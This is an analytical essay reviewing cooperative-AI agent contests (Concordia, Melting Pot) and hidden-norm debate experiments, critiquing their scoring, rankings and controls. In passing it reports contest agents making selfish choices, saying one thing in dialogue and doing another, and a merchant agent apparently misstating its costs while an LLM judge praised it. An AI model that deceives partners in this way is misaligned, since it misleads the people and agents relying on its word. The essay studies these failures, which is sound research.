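A well-designed strategy can have no effect if the base model doesn't follow it. To check whether agents followed their strategies, Smith and colleagues gave a language model the code of each agent and had it summarize the intended strategy. The model then read the log of the agent's actions and judged whether they matched the strategy. It also described each agent's negotiating style in a few sentences and rated it from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy and consistency.

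The check found that agents did not always do what they were supposed to do. They lost track of their goals, became distracted from the task or made selfish choices. Entrants had also reported frequent mismatches between an agent's dialogue and its eventual actions. An example in the strike scenario would be a worker who promises to join the strike and then goes to work.

This matters for interpreting the ratings, just as it matters in a drug trial whether the patients took the pills. If an agent ignored its theory-of-mind module, its low score shows only that this module, on this model, didn't change the behaviour enough. The score is not evidence that theory of mind is useless, since a model that followed the module's output more reliably might benefit from it. Even when an agent did act as its designers intended, the check doesn't show that the strategy caused its score, because another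 strategy might have done equally well.

The judge was also a language model, and one published example shows why its assessments should be treated with caution. A merchant called Maeve, played by the entry shuqing_bossy, tells a customer that she paid two coins for each of her slightly bruised apples, then offers them for one and a half coins and later for one and a quarter. If she told the truth about what she paid, she would lose money on every apple at either price. The judge's summary praises her adaptability, patience and cooperative intent. Smith and colleagues report that agents with better trait ratings also tended to earn more, but a judge that favors agreeable language could still overlook a bad deal.

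Smith and colleagues often attribute the failures to limitations of the underlying language model. This is plausible for a model of this size, and they note that it sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. But every agent used the same model, so the contest could not test this explanation or how well the scaffolds would transfer. Distinguishing a weakness of Gemma from a weakness in its prompts would require running the same scaffold on a second model and seeing whether the failures disappeared.

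### A change of model during development

Entrants also said in the survey that mid-contest changes to the "evaluation model" had disrupted their performance baselines. The survey summary is unclear about whether this was the model that ran the agents or the model that scored them, but changing either would make new scores incomparable with old ones. A team that added a memory component just after a change could have credited the component with a gain that came from the new model, or removed a useful component because the new model had lowered the score.

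The final ranking still compares the entries on a single model. But misleading feedback from the change may have led teams to keep or discard components, which would have affected the designs they entered. For teams whose best scores dated from before the change, both the change and overfitting to the development scenarios may explain part of the drop between development and the final evaluation.

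### Running the entries on a newer model

Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the entries on a newer model, although Smith and colleagues released the agents' code and preserved the version of Concordia they used, which is much of what a re-run would need. Gemma 2 9B is now far behind current models, so the average of 0.426 is weak evidence of how well agents could cooperate today, and the entries may rank differently on a newer model.

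The smallest useful re-run would test one entry and the rational agent on both Gemma and a newer model. The experimenter should report the normalised scores, because an Elo rating depends on which other agents are in the pool. The game master, the scoring model and the background co-players should stay on Gemma. If they changed too, a higher score could come from a better agent, more accommodating co-players, or a more lenient game master or scoring model.

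J7_se7en would be an informative choice. If it did badly because a small model couldn't handle its many questions, it should trail the baseline by less, or not at all, on a stronger model. If the gap stayed the same, the questions themselves would be the more likely cause, and removing one layer at a time would show which of them hurt performance.

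## The Concordia Contest: unseen scenarios and unfamiliar co-players

The organisers of the Concordia Contest gave every entry the same base model, so a better base model could not explain a high score. They also tested the agents in scenarios the entrants had never seen, to try to rule out high scores that came from tuning to familiar partners. Several of the organisers had used hidden scenarios in the 2023 Melting Pot Contest and found that agents can still overfit.

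### The Melting Pot Contest

Entrants to the 2023 contest submitted trained neural networks or hand-written programs, not language-model agents, to play four games from the Melting Pot suite. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) describe three phases in *Melting Pot Contest*. In the first, teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios and could read how the co-players worked. For the next ten days, they received scores on 12 hidden scenarios and could still change their agents. The organisers then ran up to three submissions from each of 23 teams on 51 hidden scenarios. These included the earlier 12, so teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test.

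Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several of the leading agents had overfitted, even though the number of teams that beat the best published baseline did not fall between the 12 practice scenarios and the final test. It was eight of 23 on both.

The winning team wrote a separate program for each game. In Territory: Rooms, where players claim walls and can attack one another, its agents began by turning and firing a beam in a fixed sequence. They took any neighbour that didn't do the same to be a co-player and attacked it when they could reach it. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, the agents lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the rest picked apples.

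A recognition signal of this kind works whatever the co-players do, so hiding the co-players does not prevent it. The contest also ranked teams only by what their own agents earned, so harming a co-player was not penalized. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-ranking teams often left the co-players with poor returns, and that this was worst with hand-written programs. In one recorded episode, two agents from the same team kill the only co-player and divide the territory between them.

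Averaging over the four games also hid the fact that the top two teams did extremely well in some games and very badly in others. Trivedi and colleagues suggest ranking by game, counting the co-players' welfare, and making the hidden scenarios more varied, since the contest's may have been too similar to the public ones.

A later analysis examined where the points came from. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social demands it makes, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, used these labels to estimate an ability profile for each entry by a statistical method called Measurement Layouts. An entry has an ability θ_j for each demand j, and a base chance ρ that applies when a demand is absent. Its expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

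Λ = ∏_j [(1 − δ_j)ρ + δ_j θ_j]

where δ_j is 1 if the scenario makes demand j and 0 if it does not. The analysis kept seven demands. If an entry's base chance is 0.95, it should score 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 in a scenario without any of them. If the scenario requires convention following and the entry's ability there is 0.6, the expected score falls to 0.95⁶ × 0.6 ≈ 0.44.

Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries had higher estimated abilities for reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leaders gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation. The profiles are rough because some demands appear in only a few scenarios. "Teaching" and "sanctioning" appear in exactly the same scenarios, so no analysis of these scores could separate them. The model also does not account for which game a scenario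 belongs to, so an entry that is bad at one game may seem to lack whichever social ability that game demands.

### Development and evaluation in Concordia

The Concordia organisers also hid the final scenarios. During the two-month development phase, a team could submit one agent a day, receive an automatic score and compare it with other teams' scores on a public leaderboard, which allowed around 60 rounds of feedback. The organisers then ran the final agents on 14 held-out scenarios.

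These scenarios used the same five substrates as before. The organisers changed the time and place of the story, the number of players and the co-players, but merchants still haggled and workers still decided whether to strike. Entrants could therefore prepare for haggling in general, but not for a particular merchant. The evaluation tested whether agents could handle new partners and settings within familiar kinds of problem.

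Smith and colleagues take resident and visitor modes from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a strategy used by most of a population can survive when a few players arrive with another. In resident mode, the evaluated agent fills most of the roles. For example, three of four friends choosing a pub might run on its scaffold, and the test is whether they keep coordinating when the fourth refuses to compromise. In visitor mode, the agent joins three friends who may already have a way of choosing, and it has to notice this and fit in.

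Two teams built agents that tried to detect copies of themselves. Secret AIgent looked for clones to cooperate with. Sherlock looked for other "Sherlock" agents and switched between a resident strategy and a visitor strategy depending on whether it found any. Cooperation between copies can help only in resident mode, because a lone visitor has no copies to meet. If such a detector worked, it would raise an agent's average over both modes without making it better at dealing with strangers. The two agents finished 20th and 23rd of 26 by Elo, below the supplied baseline. But the final rankings combine both modes, so an agent's rank doesn't show how it performed as a visitor.

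### Why scores fell after development

Several participants reported that their scores dropped after development. Smith and colleagues write that this may indicate overfitting to particular scenarios "rather than a fundamental ceiling on current LLM cooperative competence". The low final scores may therefore understate what the base model could do with a scaffold that had not been tuned to the wrong partners.

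Overfitting is plausible after so much feedback, but the evaluation also included uncooperative co-players, while all those in development were inclined to cooperate. This change would probably have lowered even an untuned agent's score.

Luck is another possible cause. Participants complained that the leaderboard was volatile, which suggests that the same agent could score quite differently from day to day. Suppose an agent's true average is 0.45 and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. A team that submits it 20 times can expect a best score of about 0.51. If the team compares its evaluation score with that best score, the agent will seem to have lost about 0.06, even if the scenarios are equally hard and the agent is unchanged.

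The baseline agent could help separate these explanations, since the entrants did not tune it. If its average score fell as much as that of the entrants' agents between the two sets of scenarios, harder scenarios would be the likely cause. If it fell less, the difference would point to tuning or to lucky development scores. Repeated runs on the old scenarios would distinguish those two. Smith and colleagues do not report this comparison.

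### The final cross-play

After the held-out scenarios, the organisers ran a second round in which the finalists played against one another. This changed the co-players again, from agents the organisers had designed to agents that rival teams had built to earn high scores. The table gives each finalist's Elo rating in both rounds and its rank in the second round under three voting methods, which all produced the same order.

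| Agent | Elo in evaluation (26 agents) | Elo in cross-play (6 agents) | Cross-play rank by Elo | Cross-play rank by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 1 | 1 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1577 | 1538 | 2 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 4 | 5 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 5 | 6 |
| MegaMind | 1588 | 1433 | 6 | 4 |

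MegaMind ranked first in the evaluation but last by Elo in the cross-play, 26 points below an agent it had previously led by 111. The winner, taehun_cgcal, had been fourth.

The two columns of ratings are not directly comparable, because each pool averages 1500 regardless of how strong its agents are. The six agents in the cross-play averaged 1556 in the evaluation, so each rating should fall by about 56 points simply because the opponents were stronger. MegaMind's fell by 155, which is 99 more than expected. After the same adjustment, taehun_cgcal gained 53 points and the baseline gained 38.

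Every agent had the same scaffold and base model in both rounds, so the change in order must come from the new co-players, other differences between the rounds, or chance. Smith and colleagues give no margins of error for the cross-play ratings, and a pool of six agents is small.

The agents' designs suggest an explanation for the result, but the round did not test it. MegaMind's "expert" personalities may have suited the organisers' co-players better than they suited the other finalists. Taehun_cgcal's search for common ground should work well among agents that also want a deal. However, the round included no version of either agent without these features, and if MegaMind had won, its ability to adapt would have seemed just as good an explanation.

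### How the ranking rule changes the result

The voting methods rank MegaMind fourth and the baseline last, while Elo ranks the baseline above MegaMind. Both rankings can be correct because they summarise the same contests differently.

Copeland's method, the simplest, counts how many rivals an agent beats in head-to-head comparisons, however narrowly. Taehun_cgcal beat all five, MegaMind beat two, and the baseline beat none. Ranked Pairs starts from the most decisive head-to-head results and accepts each one unless it would contradict those already accepted. For example, if it has accepted that A beats B and B beats C, it rejects the result that C beats A. Iterative Maximal Lotteries finds the agent, or the random mixture of agents, that no rival would beat more often than not, then removes the winners and repeats to fill the next places.

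Elo also depends on how often an agent wins. Suppose every pair of finalists meets 100 times. MegaMind beats the baseline and super_agent 55 times each but beats each of the other three only 25 times, so it wins 185 of its 500 meetings. The baseline loses to all five rivals by 45 to 55, so it wins 225. Copeland's method puts MegaMind ahead by two victories to none, while Elo puts the baseline ahead because it wins more often overall. These numbers are invented, but they fit the published order of the two agents under each rule.

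The better rule depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between two agents for the same job may care which one usually does better, but someone who will send an agent to meet many partners should care about heavy losses, which Copeland's method ignores. Neither rule measures how much an agent earned.

The choice of ranking rule matters even more in the middle of the evaluation table. Taehun_cgcal was fourth by Elo and by Iterative Maximal Lotteries, second by Copeland's method and eighth by Ranked Pairs. An experimental method that treats every run as a separate election put it 13th. If the organisers had chosen their five finalists by Ranked Pairs, Taehun_cgcal, the eventual winner, would not have reached the final.

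Smith and colleagues' account of the final contains some contradictions. They write in one place that the top five agents advanced and in another that the top six did. The cross-play tables list five submissions and the baseline, omitting the entry that had come sixth. This is consistent with the Cooperative AI Foundation's post, which lists three winners and two honourable mentions. Smith and colleagues also write that taehun_cgcal never ranked among the top five during the evaluation, but their own tables place it there under three of the five methods. They give a combined Elo rating as well, on which MegaMind is 32 points ahead of the baseline. In the text they describe this rating as covering development and cross-play, but in the table's caption they describe it as covering evaluation and cross-play. These contradictions don't change the published ratings, but the tables are more reliable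 than the text.

### What the skill tags measure

The organisers also tried to find out which skills the agents lacked. Before the contest began, they tagged each substrate with the abilities they expected it to require, so they could not choose the tags to fit the results.

| Tag | Substrates |
|---|---|
| Convention following | Reality Show |
| Discouraging antisocial behaviour | Reality Show, Labor Collective Action |
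| Persuasion | All except Haggling |
| Negotiation | Haggling, State Formation |
| Calculation | Reality Show, Haggling, Labor Collective Action |
| Coordination, hidden information, social networks | Pub Coordination |

Two of the tags concern norms. "Convention following" covers scenarios that encourage agents to adopt shared norms, rules or patterns of coordination that emerge as they interact. "Discouraging antisocial behaviour" covers scenarios where an agent has to enforce norms on others by recognising uncooperative acts and sanctioning them appropriately.

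Smith and colleagues then used a regression suited to scores between 0 and 1 to estimate how the average agent's score changes when a tag is present. They let the effect of each tag vary from agent to agent. Five tags each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination. A 15-point reduction, for example, would lower a score of 0.50 to 0.35.

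Smith and colleagues take the negative effects as evidence that the scenarios test the intended abilities. This evidence is weak, because a tag's effect may reflect anything else its scenarios share. In the published list, convention following appears only in Reality Show, so its effect could come from the difficulty of following conventions or from some other feature of that substrate. The regression may have used finer tags for individual scenarios, but 14 scenarios are still very few for separating eight overlapping tags.

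The scoring scale, which runs from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum, could also produce such an effect. Reality Show includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the possible payoffs are 0, 1, 3 and 5 and the maximum is the most one player can earn, two agents that cooperate perfectly will each score 3/5, or 0.6. A substrate could then look hard for cooperative agents because its maximum is higher than the payoff from mutual cooperation.

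Smith and colleagues also used Measurement Layouts to estimate ability profiles, adding the substrate and the agent's mode as demands. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the top agents from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The published profiles cover only agents whose scores the method predicted reasonably well. For some of the others, its predictions were less accurate than the agent's own average score.

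An "ability" in these profiles summarizes how an agent scored in scenarios with a given tag. A high persuasion score does not mean that anyone observed the agent persuading people, let alone that its scaffold has a module for persuasion. Super_agent's score might come from its theory-of-mind questions, its risk-averse strategy or the tone of its prompts.

The tags are even less informative about norm adherence, because the score is based on what an agent earned. A contestant in Reality Show could keep every agreement and score low because the others broke theirs, or score high by breaking a convention at the right moment. The regression suggests that agents earned less in scenarios where conventions were supposed to matter, but they may still have followed those conventions.

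The tags could still be useful in an ablation. A norm module should help more in scenarios that require convention following than in others. If removing the module lowered an agent's score by 10 points in the first group and 1 point in the second, that would support the builder's explanation. If it lowered both by 5 points, the module might be helping more generally, for example through extra calls or clearer instructions. Because the organisers fixed the tags in advance, a builder could not choose a favourable grouping after seeing the results.

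### Finding which component generalises

Held-out scenarios make it much less likely that a good result came from tuning the agent to those particular co-players. They don't rule out tuning to the five substrates or the scoring rule, since entrants knew both in advance. They also don't show which parts of an agent helped, since a good agent could do well even if one of its components were useless.

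A more informative test could, for example, isolate the effect of MegaMind's distinctive component, which selects an expert. An experimenter could compare the full agent with versions that always use one expert or pick one at random. All versions should make the same number of calls and run against both the organisers' held-out co-players and the other finalists. If the selector improved results with the organisers' co-players but worsened them with the finalists, it would explain MegaMind's fall. If the versions performed equally well in each round, something else would have caused its lead and later fall, perhaps the experts' prompts.

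## Hidden norms in a debate community: memory alone against norm modules on several models

The Concordia Contest compared whole agents, so its rankings could not show which component produced the scores. Wynn and colleagues made a narrower comparison, in which a newcomer joins a community that debates exam questions and enforces an unstated norm. The newcomer has either a memory of past debates or one of four norm modules, and the modules run on several base models. Adding a module raised norm adherence considerably. But the modules also add hints, extra model calls and sometimes a larger model, and the module with the best average does not infer a norm.

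### How the debate works

The newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B and its two co-players on GPT-5 Nano, both small models. They debate questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions that need expert knowledge and reasoning. Each debate has three steps:

1. All three agents write an answer with their reasons. The co-players' prompts state the norm, and they follow it in every message.
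2. If the newcomer's message satisfies the norm, the co-players show it their answers and reasons. If not, each of them replies "No response."
3. The newcomer revises its answer using whatever it has received. It gets three rounds of this, and its last answer counts.

When the newcomer does something wrong in the debate community, it always gets the same two-word reply, so it has to find the norm by comparing its own messages with those of its co-players. In Skymeadow, by contrast, a villager's scolding could name the chieftain the newcomer had disobeyed.

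The newcomer can also watch them without taking part. In each round of a debate except the last, there is a probability ε that it only watches. ε falls exponentially from 1 on the first of 50 questions to 0 on the final one, so the newcomer soon takes part in most rounds. The adherence score also counts rounds in which it only watched. Even a fast learner would therefore usually score below 100%, because it writes its first messages before it has had anything to learn from.

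### Why the norms are arbitrary

The community enforces one of 48 norms at a time. Ten use invented words, for example by requiring a message to begin with "gramblix" or to use "plok" instead of "therefore". The other 38 draw on IFEval, a public test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check. They set requirements such as including a dagger symbol, using the word "true" exactly twice, or writing fewer than 50 words.

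No model opens its messages with "gramblix" by habit, so a newcomer that does so must have picked up the word from its co-players. This reasoning is weaker for some of the other 38 norms, because model replies often contain a greeting, "Great question!" or several paragraphs even without a norm. Writing at least three paragraphs has the highest published adherence of the 48 norms, 65.8%, and part of that figure may be habit. Subtracting the newcomer's compliance rate before it had seen any debates would correct for this, but the published table of norms does not include that rate.

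### The newcomer with only a memory

In the baseline, the scaffold adds a record of the last ten debates to the newcomer's instructions. The record shows what the newcomer sent and received in each round. The model has to detect the pattern and apply it in the same call that writes the message.

This newcomer rarely followed the norm, even when Wynn and colleagues ran it on a Claude Sonnet model instead of Gemma 3 4B. Its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%, well below the accuracy in a control condition where the co-players shared their reasons whether or not the newcomer followed the norm. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that the agent needs a component that attends to norms.

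### Four norm modules

All four modules rewrite the newcomer's draft before the co-players see it, but they differ in how they decide what to change.

Direct Edit is the simplest. It gives a model several transcripts of past conversations and prompts it to make the draft consistent with the "communication patterns" in them, without requiring the model to state the norm.

Infer + Edit splits the task into two calls. The first reads transcripts in which the co-players use the norm correctly and describes the norm in a sentence or two. The second edits each draft to satisfy that description, without seeing the transcripts.

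The Contrastive module also uses the newcomer's failures. To determine whether the co-players engaged with the newcomer or shut it out, the module first prompts a model to check whether their replies address the exam question. Another call compares successful conversations among the co-players with the newcomer's unsuccessful ones to find the rule that separates them. In later debates, the module prompts the model to look for counterexamples to the current rule and revise it if necessary.

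The Theory of Mind module keeps a written record of what the newcomer believes the norm is and what each co-player seems to believe. It also rates whether each co-player is demonstrating or enforcing the norm. When it revises its hypothesis, it uses the records from the last ten debates.

The modules' prompts reveal different amounts about the task:

| Agent | Extra calls after a debate | Extra calls per message | What the prompts reveal |
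|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0 | 0 | Nothing about a norm |
| Direct Edit | 0 | 1 | There are communication patterns to match |
| Infer + Edit | 1 | 1 | Some agents follow a criterion and are unhelpful to those who don't |
| Contrastive | at least 2 | 1 | There is a hidden norm, probably about wording, symbols, format or placement |
| Theory of Mind | 5 | 1 | The same, with advice to look for small symbols at the start or end and to ignore length and style |

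### One norm, from update to edit

Suppose the norm is to begin every message with "gramblix", and the newcomer has the Theory of Mind module. This example uses invented messages but follows the module's steps.

After a debate, one model call compares the agents' messages and finds that both co-players opened with "gramblix" while the newcomer opened with "The answer is". A second call records the newcomer's best guess, perhaps that "gramblix" has to appear somewhere in the message, and what is still uncertain, such as where it has to appear. Two more calls, one for each co-player, estimate what that co-player believes. Each might conclude that the co-player puts the word first on purpose and refuses to engage with anyone who doesn't. The fifth call checks the old guess against the evidence and replaces it with "Begin every message with 'gramblix'."

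On the next question, the newcomer drafts "The answer is (C), because the reaction releases heat." The editing call receives this draft and the new rule, and returns "Gramblix. The answer is (C), because the reaction releases heat." The co-players now share their reasoning. If they chose (B) and explain why, the newcomer can correct its answer.

The module stores the rule about "gramblix", and a separate call applies it to the message, so Gemma 3 4B itself has learned nothing about the word. Across 50 questions, the module makes 250 calls to update its beliefs, plus one for every message it edits.

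### Results by module and by model

Direct Edit had the highest average norm adherence, at 61.4%. The choice of model inside the module mattered about as much as the choice of module. This table gives each model's average across the modules and its result in Infer + Edit. The last column is calculated assuming that all four modules count equally in the average.

| Model inside the module | Average | Infer + Edit | Average of the other three modules |
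|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5% | 63.3% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.8% | 5.9% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 34.5% | 11.9% | 42% |

The effect of Infer + Edit depends heavily on the model. The same prompts and code produced 63.3% adherence with one model and 5.9% with another. Both comparisons use the same baseline, a Gemma 3 4B newcomer without a module, so its score cancels out and the interaction between module and model is 63.3 − 5.9 = 57.4 percentage points.

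Wynn and colleagues attribute this to errors that pass from the first step to the second. If a model finds a usable description 30% of the time and applies it correctly 60% of the time, adherence will be about 18%. If both rates rise to 85%, adherence rises to 72%. Direct Edit avoids this because it can copy a symbol from the transcripts without describing the rule.

GPT-5 Nano's result suggests that finding the norm is harder than following it. As a co-player, it follows the norm when its prompt states it, so it can presumably write messages that comply. A description can also contain the norm and still be of little use. In one published example, the description from Infer + Edit included the required phrase "As an AI language model", but in the middle of a long passage about clear, precise reasoning based on economic or scientific principles. An editing model could satisfy most of that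 description without using the phrase.

Adherence also depended on the type of norm. It averaged 60.8% for norms that require a single local change, such as adding an emoji, and 31.7% for norms that apply to the whole message. It was much higher when agents had to use a word at least a certain number of times (41.8%) than when they had to use it an exact number of times (17.2%). For norms that require inserting something once, adherence was 83.2% with Gemma 4 31B, 51.9% with Qwen3 8B and 46.7% with GPT-5 Nano. But even Gemma 4 31B averaged only 27.6% on exact requirements.

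Some differences are hard to explain by the norm's difficulty. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed the norm of starting with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time and the equivalent norm with "zorbax" 1.6% of the time. The model may handle the two words differently. The module may also have received better examples in one run than in the other. Repeating both runs with new random seeds would help to distinguish these explanations.

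The Contrastive module scored zero on many norms, and its editing prompt may be partly responsible. The prompt instructs the model to produce plain text with "no special characters", but 16 of the 48 norms require a special symbol or an emoji. Even if the module inferred one of these norms perfectly, the prompt would still instruct the model to break it. With Qwen3 8B, the module scored 79.2% on the norm requiring a star symbol, so the model did not always follow the instruction. It scored zero on the norm requiring a star emoji. Rerunning the module without this instruction would show how many of its failures come from the prompt rather than from its method of inference.

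### Where the published figures disagree

The appendix discusses several norms individually and also lists them in a table, but the two sets of figures don't match:

| Norm | Adherence in the text | Adherence in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Include a check mark | 79.0% | 54.5% |
| Use "frim" at least three times | 62.8% | 55.0% |
| Replace "a" with "velmish" | 21.0% | 20.6% |
| Replace "and" with "drendal" | 15.2% | 12.0% |
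| Use "true" exactly twice | 5.9% | 4.6% |

The table's figures are always lower than those in the text. Its average over the 48 norms is about 36%, while the three models' averages in the text have a mean of 46%. The table may include runs that the text leaves out, such as those without a module, but Wynn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The averages for modules and models are therefore more reliable for ranking them than for measuring exactly how often agents followed the norms.

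The table also lists 71 norms instead of 48. Of the 23 extra norms, 20 have adherence below 10%, compared with only one of the 48. Wynn and colleagues describe the 48 as randomly sampled, but a random draw from these 71 would almost never leave out so many of the lowest-scoring ones. The extra norms may come from pilot runs under fewer conditions. Two entries appear to require the phrase "As an AI language model", with adherence of 31.4% and 0%, which suggests they come from different sets of runs. If difficulty influenced the choice of the 48, the averages overstate how well the modules handle norms of this kind.

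### Does the newcomer need a norm module?

Wynn and colleagues claim that language models need "an explicit normative reasoning framework" to acquire norms. In their experiment, the agents with norm modules did much better than the agent with only a memory. But the agents also differed in other ways, most of which the experiment didn't control for, so the results don't establish that reasoning about norms caused the improvement.

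Direct Edit is the best evidence against the claim. It had the highest average, although its prompt does not mention a norm and it does not infer what the group enforces. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Reading the Room*, and two colleagues define normative competence in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to particular behaviours and adjust. Direct Edit does not do the first two. It makes a draft resemble the transcripts, which works well when the norm is the most noticeable thing the co-players have in common. Wynn and colleagues use decoy behaviours to test what happens when it is not.

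The people who wrote the Contrastive and Theory of Mind prompts already knew which kinds of norm the catalogue contained. The Theory of Mind module did especially well on symbols, which its prompt tells it to look for. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that its instruction to ignore length is unhelpful when the norm is to write fewer than 30 words. One would expect this pattern if the hints in the prompts contributed to the gain, though symbols are also easier for the other modules.

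Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, tested a much vaguer hint, without any module. They showed eight models group chats whose members followed an unstated norm, such as not apologising for an obvious mistake, and asked for the next message. With an ordinary prompt, the models followed the norm in 33.2% of the 38 scenarios on average. With a prompt that said there might be "a repeated local pattern or norm" in the chat, they followed it in 46.1%. Two prompts with similar instructions but no mention of a norm barely changed the average, so the improvement probably came from the hint.

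The effect of the hint varied greatly between models:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

With only 38 scenarios, the smaller differences could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the answers, including its own, but the main pattern remained when Claude Opus 4.8 judged them instead. A one-sentence hint can thus produce as large a gain as many modules do, but only on some models. A prompt-only control for the debate community would have to test every model that the modules use, since a hint that fails on Gemma 3 4B might succeed on Gemma 4 31B.

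Winiarek and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the model to find similar earlier messages and imitate the responses. They report that such prompts can bring scores close to the maximum, but they left this one out of their main results because it tests whether a model can obey an instruction to copy. Direct Edit's prompt comes close to such an instruction because it asks the model to match the communication patterns in past conversations. The obvious control is to add that request to the memory-only newcomer's prompt. If the newcomer's adherence rose to near 60%, the module would have little effect of its own.

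Infer + Edit with Gemma 4 31B gives the newcomer at least one additional call per message to a model with almost eight times as many parameters as its own. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a comparison can change when agents use more similar numbers of tokens. It tests three memory and skill modules on agents that carry out tasks on websites, and compares them with a plain agent allowed up to 15 steps instead of 10. The extra steps brought the plain agent's total token use closer to that of the agents with modules. On all three base models, the plain agent completed the most tasks on the main benchmark. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, it completed 44.8%, compared with 39.3% to 41.0% for the others. The match in token use was only approximate, and the plain agent also received web pages with duplicated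 text removed, which may have helped it.

Extra calls are less likely to explain the whole gain in the debate community. A model that reviews a draft with no reason to imitate its co-players will probably improve the argument and leave out "gramblix". A matched-call control would test this by sending Gemma 4 31B each draft and the record of the last ten debates, and asking only for a better message. Also asking it to match the group's patterns would then show how much of the gain comes from combining a stronger model with a plain instruction.

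**Editing after the message is written.** The baseline newcomer has one model call in which to answer a hard question, keep to 200 words, follow a strict format and obey a norm it has to discover. A module's editing call starts with a finished answer and can be devoted to the norm. A newcomer without a module might therefore have recognised the norm but failed to apply it. Wynn and colleagues could check this by stating the true norm in the memory-only newcomer's prompt. If Gemma 3 4B still broke the norm half the time, half of its failures would be unrelated to inferring the norm.

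Another control would put the module's description into the newcomer's prompt before it writes and skip the edit. If adherence remained high, the description would explain it, whereas a collapse would mean that the edit is essential. A third agent could have only its memory and use Gemma 3 4B both to write a draft and to edit it.

Late editing also complicates the accuracy results. The module's output is the final answer, and the Direct Edit and Infer + Edit prompts do not tell the model to keep the answer unchanged. A stronger editor might therefore correct a wrong answer while adding an emoji. Wynn and colleagues show that newcomers that followed the norms more closely also answered more questions correctly, and attribute this to access to the debate. Comparing the answers before and after each edit would show whether the editor also contributed to the accuracy gain.

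**A weak memory baseline.** The two agents may also learn from different examples. When the memory-only newcomer breaks the norm in a debate, its record gains its own faulty messages and a set of refusals. As it watches less and participates more, these debates can push good examples out of the ten-debate window. Infer + Edit works from examples of correct use and keeps its description after those examples are gone. Giving the memory-only newcomer the same transcripts as the module would remove this difference.

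The failure with Claude Sonnet seems to rule out a weak newcomer model as the explanation, but models from that family can be poor at using a long, unprocessed record. Wang (2026), in *MemDelta*, asked several models about facts in conversation histories of about 115,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Given the full history, Claude Sonnet answered 14.0% of 300 questions correctly and refused to answer 188, often saying that the information wasn't there. Its accuracy rose to 44.7% when a search step selected the relevant passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the full history, scoring 70% on 100 questions, compared with 56% with the search step. The newcomer's record of ten debates is probably shorter than these histories, so the problem may be less severe. Still, the failure is limited evidence about memory in general because it involves one model and one form of memory.

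Wang also found that changing a seemingly minor detail of a baseline can reverse a comparison. Mem0, a memory system that extracts and stores facts, led a simple search baseline by 11 percentage points, but trailed it by about 1 point after Wang replaced only the model that the baseline uses to compare texts for similarity. A fair test of memory in the debate community would include at least one version that selects or organises the records, in addition to one that pastes in the last ten debates.

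### Adapting to a group without a module

*SCENE*, the group-chat benchmark, offers some evidence that strong models can respond to norms without a module or a hint. After a sanction, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down in 84.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79.7%. The four open models did so in 57.6% to 71.9% of cases. Backing down does not necessarily mean that the agent learned the norm, because an apology counts even if the agent does not know what it did wrong.

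A second measure, which comes closer to measuring learning, is the correlation between how many examples of the norm an agent saw before its first breach and how many breaches it committed later. If agents learn by watching, this correlation should be negative. It was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both modest but statistically distinguishable from zero. For the four open models, it was indistinguishable from zero.

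These results don't directly contradict those from the debate community. The norms in *SCENE* resemble real social conventions, such as using first names or giving short answers, which the models know from training. The sanctions are also more informative than "No response." Agents backed down more often after direct criticism (80.4%) than after mockery (61.4%), so less explicit feedback seems to make adaptation harder. A newcomer might therefore need more help in the debate community than in an ordinary group chat. But a small model's need for a module is weak evidence about whether Claude Opus 4.7 would need one. Testing that would only require changing the newcomer's base model and running it with and without a sentence saying that the group may have a norm.

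## Hidden norms in a debate community: what the modules copy and which parts matter

In the runs where Direct Edit reached 61.4% adherence, the norm was the only odd behaviour that Wynn and colleagues had given the co-players. In other runs, they gave the co-players extra habits, first ones with little downside and then ones with a large downside, to see whether newcomers would copy those too. In a separate experiment, they tested whether adding parts to the Theory of Mind module improved it.

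### Habits that nobody enforces

The habits come from the same list as the norms, but never match the norm in force. One co-player might include a star in its messages, and another might use the invented word "velmish". The newcomer doesn't need to copy either habit to receive the co-players' reasoning. Wynn and colleagues measure over-imitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copies at least one habit, whether or not it also follows the norm.

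Newcomers that followed the norm better also copied the habits more. Many combinations of module and model copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which Wynn and colleagues designed to focus on sanctions, reduced the copying only somewhat.

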